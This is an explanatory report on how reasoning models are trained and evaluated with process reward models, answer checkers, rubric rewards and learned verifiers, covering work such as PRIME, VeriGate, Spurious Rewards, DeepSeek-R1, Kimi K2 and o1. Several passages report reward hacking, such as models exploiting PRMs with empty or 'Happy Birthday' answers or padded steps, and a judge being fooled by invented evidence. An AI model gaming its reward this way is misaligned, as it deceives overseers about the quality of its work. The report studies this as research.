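Some of the exploits are crude. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained against a PRM ended up answering mathematics questions with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. In another run, the reward accidentally penalised solutions with more steps, so the model put everything into one enormous step. In *ScalePRM* (2025), where the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the model instead wrote more and more steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a PRM trained on step labels with one trained without them. Models learned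 to exploit both, but took longer to exploit the one trained without labels.

An obvious remedy is to mix the two kinds of reward. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) gives a formula from earlier work:

r_mix = λ × (average step score) + (1 − λ) × r_corr,

where r_corr is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the weight of the PRM. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a group contains four solutions with these invented scores:

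| Final answer | Average step score | Mixed reward | Difference from group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | 0.80 | +0.425 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.075 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.225 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.275 |

The second solution is wrong, but it scores above the group average because its steps look good, so training makes it more likely. An answer checker alone would have made it less likely. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by using PRM scores only to rank wrong solutions against one another, so that the final answer remains the main signal. Giving the PRM too much weight in a mixed reward can also make training fail. When *Stop Summation* doubled the process part of its mixed reward, accuracy collapsed at step 365.

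### Step scores from final answers

Retraining a PRM throughout would deal with the drift, but people can't label the steps of millions of new solutions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* offers a way to get step scores from final-answer labels alone. It starts with two copies of a language model, keeps one fixed as a reference and trains the other. The score of a whole solution y is

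r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the trained copy writes y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference writes it, and β is a constant. Training raises the score of solutions with right answers and lowers the score of the rest, as for any outcome reward model (ORM).

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

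r(y) = Σ_t β log [π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)].

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. Each term of the sum is the score for one token, and a step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

In a three-step solution with β = 0.05, the value Cui and colleagues used, the trained copy might assign the first step a quarter of the probability the reference does, the second step twice the probability and the third step the same probability. The steps would then score 0.05 × ln(1/4) ≈ −0.069, 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ +0.035 and 0. These add up to about −0.035, which is also the score of the whole solution, since the trained copy assigns it half the probability the reference does.

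The first step can get a low score without anyone marking it as bad, because similar steps appear more often in wrong solutions than in right ones. The resulting "implicit" PRM did better than a Math-Shepherd-style PRM while using less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further.

### PRIME

Cui and colleagues used this idea in a training method called PRIME. The language model writes four solutions to each question, and a rule-based checker marks them. Those marks update the implicit PRM. The language model then learns from the sum of two advantages, one from the checker's marks and one from the PRM's token scores.

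"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" compares training with the checker alone to training with PRIME. Both runs started from a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that had been trained to imitate 230,000 worked solutions, and both lasted 240 updates.

| Test (%) | Before reinforcement learning | Checker alone | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
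| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 |

Training with the checker alone produced about two thirds of PRIME's gain. PRIME also learned faster, reaching the same training reward in 40% of the updates. The PRIME run continued to 592 updates and reached an average of 43.9%, but the checker-only run stopped at 240. With more training, the checker-only run might have caught up, in which case the token scores would have saved time without improving the final average.

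PRIME is good evidence that step-level scores can help, but it fits poorly with the claim that oversight research deserves credit for the benefit. Lightman and colleagues valued process supervision partly because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. In PRIME, no person judges any reasoning, and training would not penalize a bad habit that never affects the final answer.

### A PRM for the questions every attempt gets wrong

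VeriGate uses a conventional PRM for only some groups of answers. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training follows ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, training uses the PRM's scores, and each step's value is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. VeriGate compares these sums with the group average, so the model gains nothing from a trick that raises all of them equally.

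Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen models on school and competition mathematics and tested them on six sets of problems. These are plain averages of their scores:

| Source of the reward | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker (GRPO) | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Answer checker (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6 | not tested |
| PRM only, one score per solution | 10.0 | 40.9 |
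| PRM only, separate step scores | 21.7 | not tested |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The improvement over GRPO is 3.0 points for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, in which a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME counts as 50%. More than two thirds of the small model's improvement comes from one test, AMC. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, achieves more than half of the small model's improvement.

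Replacing the checker with a PRM hurt the small model much more than the PRM helped in VeriGate. The larger model lost only about one point, so the damage varies a good deal between models. To look for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues scored the solutions with a second PRM not used in training. The model trained on the PRM alone averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and 0.03 on the second one. VeriGate's scores were 0.20 and 0.14.

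PRIME and VeriGate suggest that step scores can add a few percentage points if a rule-based checker still controls the reward. Both experiments were much smaller than R1, where DeepSeek judged the advantage too small to justify the extra computation.

### Can a model learn to judge steps from answers alone?

A separate process reward model (PRM) adds less if outcome rewards already teach a model to tell good steps from bad ones. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is PRM Necessary?* using ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in which a judge has to find the errors. The score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

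| Judge | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7 billion parameters | 31.5 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, 7 billion | 56.5 |
| Best PRM tested, 72 billion | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.7 |

R1 and QwQ-32B beat every PRM in the comparison, although nobody had trained them to grade steps. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the reasoning models could think at length before judging, while the PRMs scored steps directly. R1 had also been trained by imitation and with preference reward models. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and no PRM. The model got better at finding errors as its accuracy rose, and on GSM8K and MATH its error-finding improved faster than its accuracy at first.

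They then used the best PRM to choose among 8 to 64 answers from R1 and QwQ-32B on three competitions. They write that existing PRMs often do worse than majority voting on such models. Their figures show mostly ties, though a PRM that only matches a vote still isn't worth running. Of 24 comparisons, the PRM tied with the vote in 17, lost five and won two, and most of the wins and losses were by a single problem.

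The models did somewhat better when they chose among their own answers, but they were poor judges of solutions to hard problems. QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions to one competition problem, and two were right. R1 judged 82% of ProcessBench solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself, compared with 69% when it couldn't. This seriously limits their use in oversight, which needs judges for work that is hard to get right. The conference abstract of *Is PRM Necessary?* calls for combining process supervision with further reinforcement learning, a more cautious conclusion than the title suggests.

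### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The comparisons so far assume that the reward teaches the model to reason. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questioned this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, it shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

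Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves one in 60% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average accuracy rises from 2% to 30%, but the trained model can solve only one of the problems, while the base model would almost certainly solve both if given 256 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version solved.

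Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 school problems it rarely solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one answer with sound reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every k, so imitating a stronger model added something new.

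Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, and they left open whether much more training would eventually let a model solve problems that its base model can't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can do this if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. That would not contradict Yue and colleagues, who were writing about the methods in use at the time. They also studied only outcome rewards, so their results don't show whether step scores would expand the range of problems a model can solve.

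### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and trained models on rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and improved with every reward they tried:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
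| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The researchers trace part of the effect to this model's habit of writing Python code in its reasoning, though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

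Random rewards can produce gains because of the clipping in GRPO's objective. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.1 stops gaining probability once it reaches 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit, because that would be 1.08. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

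The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when the reward depended on the right answer, and Llama models usually gained nothing from spurious rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding right answers worked clearly better on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

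That last result fits the suspicion that Qwen had seen some of the older test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results like this to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised shortcuts. The latter explanation assumes that questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account. Its authors believe their own training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and they find that random rewards under clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is. They don't regard this effect as a substitute for a real reward.

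This dispute also affects the case for process rewards, because PRIME started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved with random rewards, and VeriGate used other Qwen2.5 models. Both compared two rewards on the same model, so the differences are still some evidence, but neither shows that step scores would help a different model family.

### If the ability was already there

R1-Zero's success with such a crude reward is less surprising if the base model already had much of the ability. One bit per solution is very little information for teaching a model mathematics, but it may be enough to make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Pretraining would then explain most of the success, and the choice between a rule-based checker and a PRM would matter less than people debating verifiers assume.

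R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 198 hours. If a process reward had cut the number of updates by 60%, as PRIME did for a much smaller model, DeepSeek would have saved only about five days, minus any time the process reward model needed. This rough estimate leaves out the months researchers may spend finding a method that works. Ideas about verifiers could have saved or wasted much more time during that search.

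If a model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, that ability is of little use to anyone who can't tell which attempt is right. Making it dependable was a real advance, even if the base model could already produce the solutions occasionally.

Process rewards could help most on problems the base model almost never solves, but the evidence that they do is still weak. VeriGate reduced the number of questions with no correct attempts faster than GRPO did. But on questions chosen because the model still failed them after a first round of training, the share of correct answers stayed close to zero whether training used GRPO, a PRM alone or VeriGate.

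## Where are learned reward models still used in training?

DeepSeek trained two reward models for the last stage of R1's training, one to score how helpful a response was and another to score how safe it was. It used them for requests like writing a cover letter or giving advice, where a program can't check the quality of a response as it can check the answer to a sum. DeepSeek did not use learned models to reward R1's reasoning.

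### R1's helpfulness and safety models

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on pairs of responses, with one marked as better. In ordinary RLHF, people make these comparisons, but DeepSeek used its chat model V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order so that neither gained from its position. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and dropped pairs with close scores. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs, none of them on reasoning questions.

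In the usual form of this method, the reward model gives each response a number s, and the probability that response A beats response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If A's number is 2 higher, A should win about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then uses the number as the reward.

The helpfulness model scored only R1's final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it. The safety model scored both the answer and the chain of thought. DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts, each with a model-written response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It was the only learned reward in R1's training that depended on the chain of thought, and it scored the reasoning for harmful content rather than for mistakes.

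GRPO makes training very sensitive to small errors in a reward model's scores. Unlike an answer checker, a reward model rarely gives two responses the same score. Suppose four responses score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, and their other rewards are equal. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages, so the differences of 0.01 affect training as much as differences of 0.1 would, even if they come only from a quirk of the reward model.

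DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. It published a graph in which the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces falls.

The graph is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks, because even a perfectly accurate helpfulness model might produce the same two curves if training a model to be helpful made it worse at programming. To show hacking, DeepSeek would need evidence that scores kept rising after the responses stopped becoming more helpful. Either explanation is a good reason to stop early and would worry a developer who wanted to use a preference model throughout training.

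### What the last stage achieved

The table compares R1 just before and just after this stage. Scores are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.2 | 71.5 |
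| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 1746 | 2029 |

Scores on general requests rose substantially, while mathematics and science scores barely changed. An earlier stage of rule-based training had raised the AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points and lowered the ArenaHard score by 3.8, so rewarding correct answers did little to make R1 a better assistant.

Codeforces is the exception among the reasoning tests. Nearly half of its improvement from R1-Zero to R1 (283 of 585 rating points) came in this last stage. The preference models probably didn't cause the gain, since the rating fell when DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness model for too long. The gain probably came from the first 1,300 steps, which used only rule-based rewards, but DeepSeek doesn't report scores at step 1,300.

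The gains on general requests also call for some caution, because GPT-4 Turbo graded both AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and V3 had used ArenaHard's prompt format when it judged the training pairs. R1 may therefore have learned partly to produce answers that language models rate highly in comparisons. Human votes are a better check. On 24 January 2025, after an adjustment for style, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous responses. That ranking supports the claim that people liked R1, but it covers only the finished model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the last stage.

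### Rubric rewards

A preference model gives one overall score, which doesn't show what was good or bad about a response. Since 2025, many researchers have used rubric rewards instead. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often a different one for each question. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies this to agents that search for information and write research reports. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the scores are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted average

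R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where s_j is the rescaled score for criterion j and w_j is its weight. For a report on whether coffee raises blood pressure, a rubric with invented weights and scores might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates short-term from long-term effects | 3 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Describes the results of relevant trials correctly | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
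| Explains how certain the evidence is | 1 | 0 | 0.0 |

The reward is (3 + 1 + 0)/6 ≈ 0.67. A second report that also explained the uncertainty fully would get 0.83, so training could favour it even though there is no single correct answer to check either report against.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as the simplest case of this method, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program that checks whether the answer matches. That is mathematically correct, but most rubric rewards use a language model as the judge instead of a program, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This difference mattered most to DeepSeek. For example, a report might satisfy the second criterion above with a convincing account of a trial that never took place. *DEEPRUBRIC* guards against this by giving the judge supporting evidence for each factual criterion, which makes it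 partly a reference-based judge.

Rubrics also require many judgements. If R1's training had used ten criteria per question, each update of 512 outputs would have needed 5,120 judgements. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways to produce them. In one, a model with 8 billion parameters writes a judgement on each criterion, and a program converts it to yes or no. In the other, a simple classifier attached to a frozen model estimates the probability that the response meets the criterion, without generating any text.

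Developers can also use rubrics where a program can already check the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used answer checking for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and did better than with either reward alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematics that an answer checker would let through. These rubrics address a problem that Uesato and colleagues measured in 2022, in which models reach right answers through wrong reasoning.

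*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based model to help choose which of a coding agent's attempts would become training examples. This encouraged good working habits and improved results on the test set, and the judge didn't have to be an expert programmer. The model only selected examples for imitation, and the paper left its use as a reward for reinforcement learning to future work. The paper also found that writing good rubrics was still largely manual. Once written, though, a rubric can be applied to any number of responses.

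### Kimi K2 as its own critic

The experiments in these papers often use small models. The model trained in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, has 4 billion parameters. But Moonshot used rubric rewards to train Kimi K2, a large commercial model released in July 2025. K2 answers without a long chain of thought, so it isn't a reasoning model in this report's sense, but Moonshot based K2's reinforcement learning on the method it had used for the reasoning model Kimi k1.5.

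According to Kimi's announcement of K2, mathematics and competition programming are easy to verify, while a research report usually isn't. For tasks that are hard to verify, K2 acts as its own critic. Moonshot first trained it as a critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During training, K2 writes several responses to a request, then compares them in pairs against three rubrics. One describes the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, another is meant to prevent reward hacking, and people wrote the third for particular kinds of request.

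A model that grades its own work may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Moonshot responds by continuing to train the model as a critic on tasks with checkable results, where a program can check whether the critic preferred the better response. Updating the critic should also limit the loss of accuracy that Cui and colleagues measured in fixed process reward models.

This safeguard depends on skill at judging checkable tasks carrying over to other tasks. It may well carry over to factual questions, since careful reading helps with both. It is less obvious why practice on mathematics would teach a model to recognise a good short story.

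### The "universal verifier" reports

OpenAI's methods matter most to the dispute, but the evidence about its learned judges is mostly second-hand. Shortly before GPT-5's release in August 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* reported that OpenAI relied increasingly on a "universal verifier". The system reportedly rated the quality of responses automatically, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI had reportedly also used it for the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

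The Decoder's article draws heavily on The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, which cites people involved in developing OpenAI's models. But The Decoder names no source for its sentences on the verifier. It cites Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, only for the suggestion that this reinforcement learning system could become the basis for artificial general intelligence.

Other accounts at the time described the universal verifier as a language model that researches another model's answer in various sources before grading it. If they were right, the judge had more computing power and better tools than the model it graded. That could make it much harder to fool, but the accounts don't cover how OpenAI trained it, how often it was wrong or how much of the reward came from it.

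However, The Decoder also reported that o3 answered expert-level questions during training and improved by comparing its answers with human solutions. That would be closer to a reference-based judge than to a verifier that works without a known answer. It would also suggest that OpenAI, like DeepSeek, used known answers for at least part of its reasoning training. The evidence is thin, since the article again gives no source for this detail.

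According to The Information, much of o3's published improvement disappeared when OpenAI turned it into a chat model. R1's Codeforces score also fell as DeepSeek made the model more conversational. DeepSeek blamed too much training against a reward model, whereas The Decoder attributes o3's loss to too little training for real conversation.

OpenAI's own documents are more reliable than the press reports, but narrower in scope. The *GPT-5* system card reports progress in writing, coding and health, and in reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It also introduces safe-completions, an approach to safety training that aims to prevent disallowed content. Good writing and useful health advice are hard to reward with an answer key alone, so OpenAI probably had some way to score open-ended responses, but these goals don't show whether it was the system described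 in the press reports.

The laboratories document a more modest role for learned rewards than the press reported. DeepSeek used them briefly, for helpfulness and safety, and Moonshot used a self-critic for tasks without checkable answers. For OpenAI's 2025 models, the claim that a learned verifier also drove progress on the hardest reasoning problems depends on press reports.

### Critiques as a training signal

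Many newer judges write a critique before they give a verdict. Oversight researchers took an early interest in critiques because a person who can't find a mistake in a long answer may still recognise it once someone points it out. McAleese and colleagues' models wrote critiques for code reviewers. Critiques like these can also improve training indirectly, because reviewers who catch more mistakes give a reward model more accurate labels.

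A developer can also leave out the reviewer and base the reward on the verdict that follows the critique. This takes fewer resources, but nobody checks whether the critique is sound, so a judge could be rewarded for reaching the right verdict for a bad reason.

*EnGRICH* (2026) uses human-written critiques to train judges that write better ones. The judge writes several assessments of the same input, and a second, frozen model compares the critiques with a rubric of key points. When every assessment reaches the wrong verdict, the judge revises one of them using the rubric and the labels for that assessment's key points. If the revision succeeds, it replaces one of the group in training.

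The system also learns to write rubrics, and it tests them only against the original assessments. Otherwise a rubric could score well against a revised assessment it had helped to produce. Like the model it judges, a judge in training can learn to earn more reward without improving.

### Oversight research or product needs?

The strongest link to oversight research is the basic method of training reward models on human feedback, which *DeepSeek-R1* traces to a 2017 paper by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and his colleagues. R1's helpfulness model follows this method, except that V3 made the judgments that people had made in 2017.

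Kimi Team also cites McAleese and colleagues on critiques, which is a second link to oversight research. K2's training also included a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Oversight researchers have long worried about models that deceive their supervisors, though any company would want to catch a model that lies about finishing a task.

Rubrics also resemble scalable oversight, since both replace one hard judgement with several easier ones, but the similarity is weak evidence that rubrics came from oversight research. Examiners have long marked essays against written criteria, and *Rubrics as Rewards* presents its method as a way to extend RLVR to tasks without a single correct answer. Scalable oversight has a different aim, which is to supervise systems whose work people can't judge.

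What these judges reward suggests that companies use them to meet product needs. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on everyday requests, the kind that AlpacaEval and ArenaHard test. Even in its history of human feedback, *DeepSeek-R1* gives "engagement and brevity" as its example of what reinforcement learning can add to a dialogue system. Moonshot wanted K2 to write good research reports, which customers will also pay for.

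R1's safety reward model doesn't settle whether reasoning models needed verifiers from oversight research. It did serve a safety purpose, and DeepSeek warned that better reasoning could make R1's answers to dangerous requests more practical. But the model sorted responses by guidelines that people had already written. A company with a public chatbot needs such a model whether or not it cares about supervising systems more capable than people.

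It is therefore reasonable to credit oversight research with part of the method, though ordinary product needs explain most of what companies now do with it. If Christiano was right that others would have developed RLHF anyway, oversight research's contribution to the method is little evidence of when these judges would have appeared without it.

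## Do reasoning systems use verifiers when they answer?

Learned verifiers can also choose among a system's answers after training. OpenAI used one this way for some of the results it announced with o1, though it may not have used one in training.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose a shop raises the price of a $50 coat by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The coat now costs $48, because 20% of $60 is $12. A model answers the question five times and a verifier scores each solution, with these invented results:

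| Attempt | Answer | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | $50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | $48 | 0.90 |
| 4 | $50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $52 | 0.10 |

Majority voting returns the most common answer, $50, which is wrong. Best-of-N reranking returns the answer from the highest-scoring solution, $48. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and also returns $48, since 0.90 is more than 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.75. It would return $50 if the verifier had given each of the three $50 solutions 0.35.

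Voting needs no verifier and works well when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large vote will almost always be right. If the other 60% of attempts all give the same wrong answer, a large vote will almost always choose it, though a good verifier could still find the right one. Simple voting also requires answers that match exactly, which rules out essays and most computer programs.

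A verifier can also guide the writing of a solution. Beam search with 16 candidates and a width of four works like this:

1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. A process reward model (PRM) scores them, and the system keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four different next steps for each, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. The system repeats the scoring and writing until the solutions are complete, then chooses among their answers.

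Lookahead search adds a simulation before the PRM scores a candidate. The model continues the candidate for up to k more steps, and the PRM scores the result. This should make the scores more accurate, but it multiplies the compute needed by about k + 1.

### Guided search before o1

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* and the same 500 MATH problems as Lightman and colleagues.

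Snell et al. first trained a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of step labels and the best-known dataset from research on process supervision. The dataset was of little use for Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N reranking easily exploited the PRM, probably because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and PaLM 2 wrote differently. Scoring steps still worked when they trained a PRM on automatic labels, using the Math-Shepherd method. That PRM consistently did better than an outcome reward model.

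Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few samples, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods with the same amount of computation. Snell and colleagues think the searches were exploiting the process reward model's mistakes. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

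The results also depended on how hard a problem was for the model. On easier problems, beam search got worse as the number of samples grew. On moderately hard ones, it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest fifth, no method made much progress. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. This comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem that the researchers drew to estimate difficulty.

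DeepSeek had dropped PRMs from training, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that they can still rerank answers well and help guide a search, citing this study.

### How much voting leaves for a verifier to do

Reasoning models gain a good deal from voting alone. These AIME 2024 scores come from OpenAI and DeepSeek:

| Model | One answer (%) | Majority vote (%) | Answers per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 64 |
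| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 64 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 64 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 86.7 | 16 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 64 |

Voting among its answers raised R1-Zero's score by about 1.3 questions on a 15-question exam. DeepSeek's accounts differ on how many answers were in the vote. The January 2025 report gives the same 86.7% score for a vote among 64 answers.

A verifier could not have improved much on R1's vote. On 90.0% of the questions, at least one of R1's 64 attempts was right, so even a perfect verifier choosing among them would have beaten the vote by only 3.3 percentage points. This may help explain why Feng and colleagues found that their best PRM mostly tied with voting on R1's answers. A verifier may be able to add more on harder tests.

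OpenAI used a verifier to get o1's highest score on AIME 2024. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI reported 93% after "re-ranking 1000 samples with a learned scoring function", ten points more than with a majority vote over 64 samples. Most of that gain probably came from the scoring function rather than the extra samples. A vote settles on the model's most common answer as samples accumulate, so going from 64 votes to 1,000 would probably have changed little.

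OpenAI did not say how it trained this function or whether the function scored single steps or whole solutions. Cobbe and colleagues used the same basic method in 2021. The scoring function explains little of o1's advance over GPT-4o, because o1 scored 74% with a single answer.

### Choosing programs in contests

The clearest accounts of selection come from programming contests, which limit submissions. In 2024, OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The system wrote many programs for each of six problems and could submit 50 per problem. It chose which to submit using the contest's public tests, model-written tests and a learned scoring function.

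It scored 213 points. OpenAI estimated that submitting programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so selection added an estimated 57 points. OpenAI didn't separate the learned function's contribution from that of the tests.

When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection strategy. The contest's hidden tests were in effect doing the selecting. The model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selector missed many of them. Compared with random submissions, the selector added only 57 points, while allowing 10,000 submissions added 206.

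OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o3 passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions per problem. It wrote 1,000 programs per problem and chose among them with a much simpler method than the earlier system, which had written 10,000 for each part of a problem.

o3 had also learned to test its own work. It sometimes wrote a second program that solved the problem by brute force, trying every possibility. Such a program is too slow for the contest but easy to get right, so o3 could compare the two programs' outputs on small inputs. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* credits habits like this with replacing the hand-built selection, and concludes that "large-scale RL training alone" can reach the highest level. That goes too far, because the system still had to choose 50 programs out of 1,000.

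OpenAI kept using trained models to judge solutions in contests in 2025. The Decoder reported that at that year's IOI, several general-purpose models wrote solutions, and another model and a basic heuristic chose among them. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. He said OpenAI hadn't trained any model specifically for the contest. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems on its first submission and the hardest one on its ninth.

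Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI went from using a specially trained scoring function, combined with tests, to using a general reasoning model that both wrote and judged programs. A model trained to solve programming problems may learn to judge programs well without separate training as a verifier. The accounts don't show whether OpenAI had also trained this model as a verifier.

Researchers outside OpenAI have published similar systems. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 IOI with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Their system generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks them and submits programs from the groups in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines reinforcement learning on executable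 tests with a method that repeatedly refines programs while the system is answering, and tests this approach on the 2025 and 2026 contests. The paper notes that existing systems often change the training data, model size and computation per answer at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the selection contributed.

### What contest results say about ordinary products

A system entered in a contest may differ considerably from the product a company sells. ARC Prize, which runs the abstract puzzle test ARC-AGI, found that o1 did only modestly on it and asked why the model had done so much better on AIME and at the IOI. The IOI result may be partly due to OpenAI having entered a specially trained model with its own selection system.

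ARC Prize described o1 as using chain-of-thought reasoning both in training and when it answers. This was an outsider's interpretation of what OpenAI had published, and it doesn't show whether o1 also generated several hidden answers and chose one before replying.

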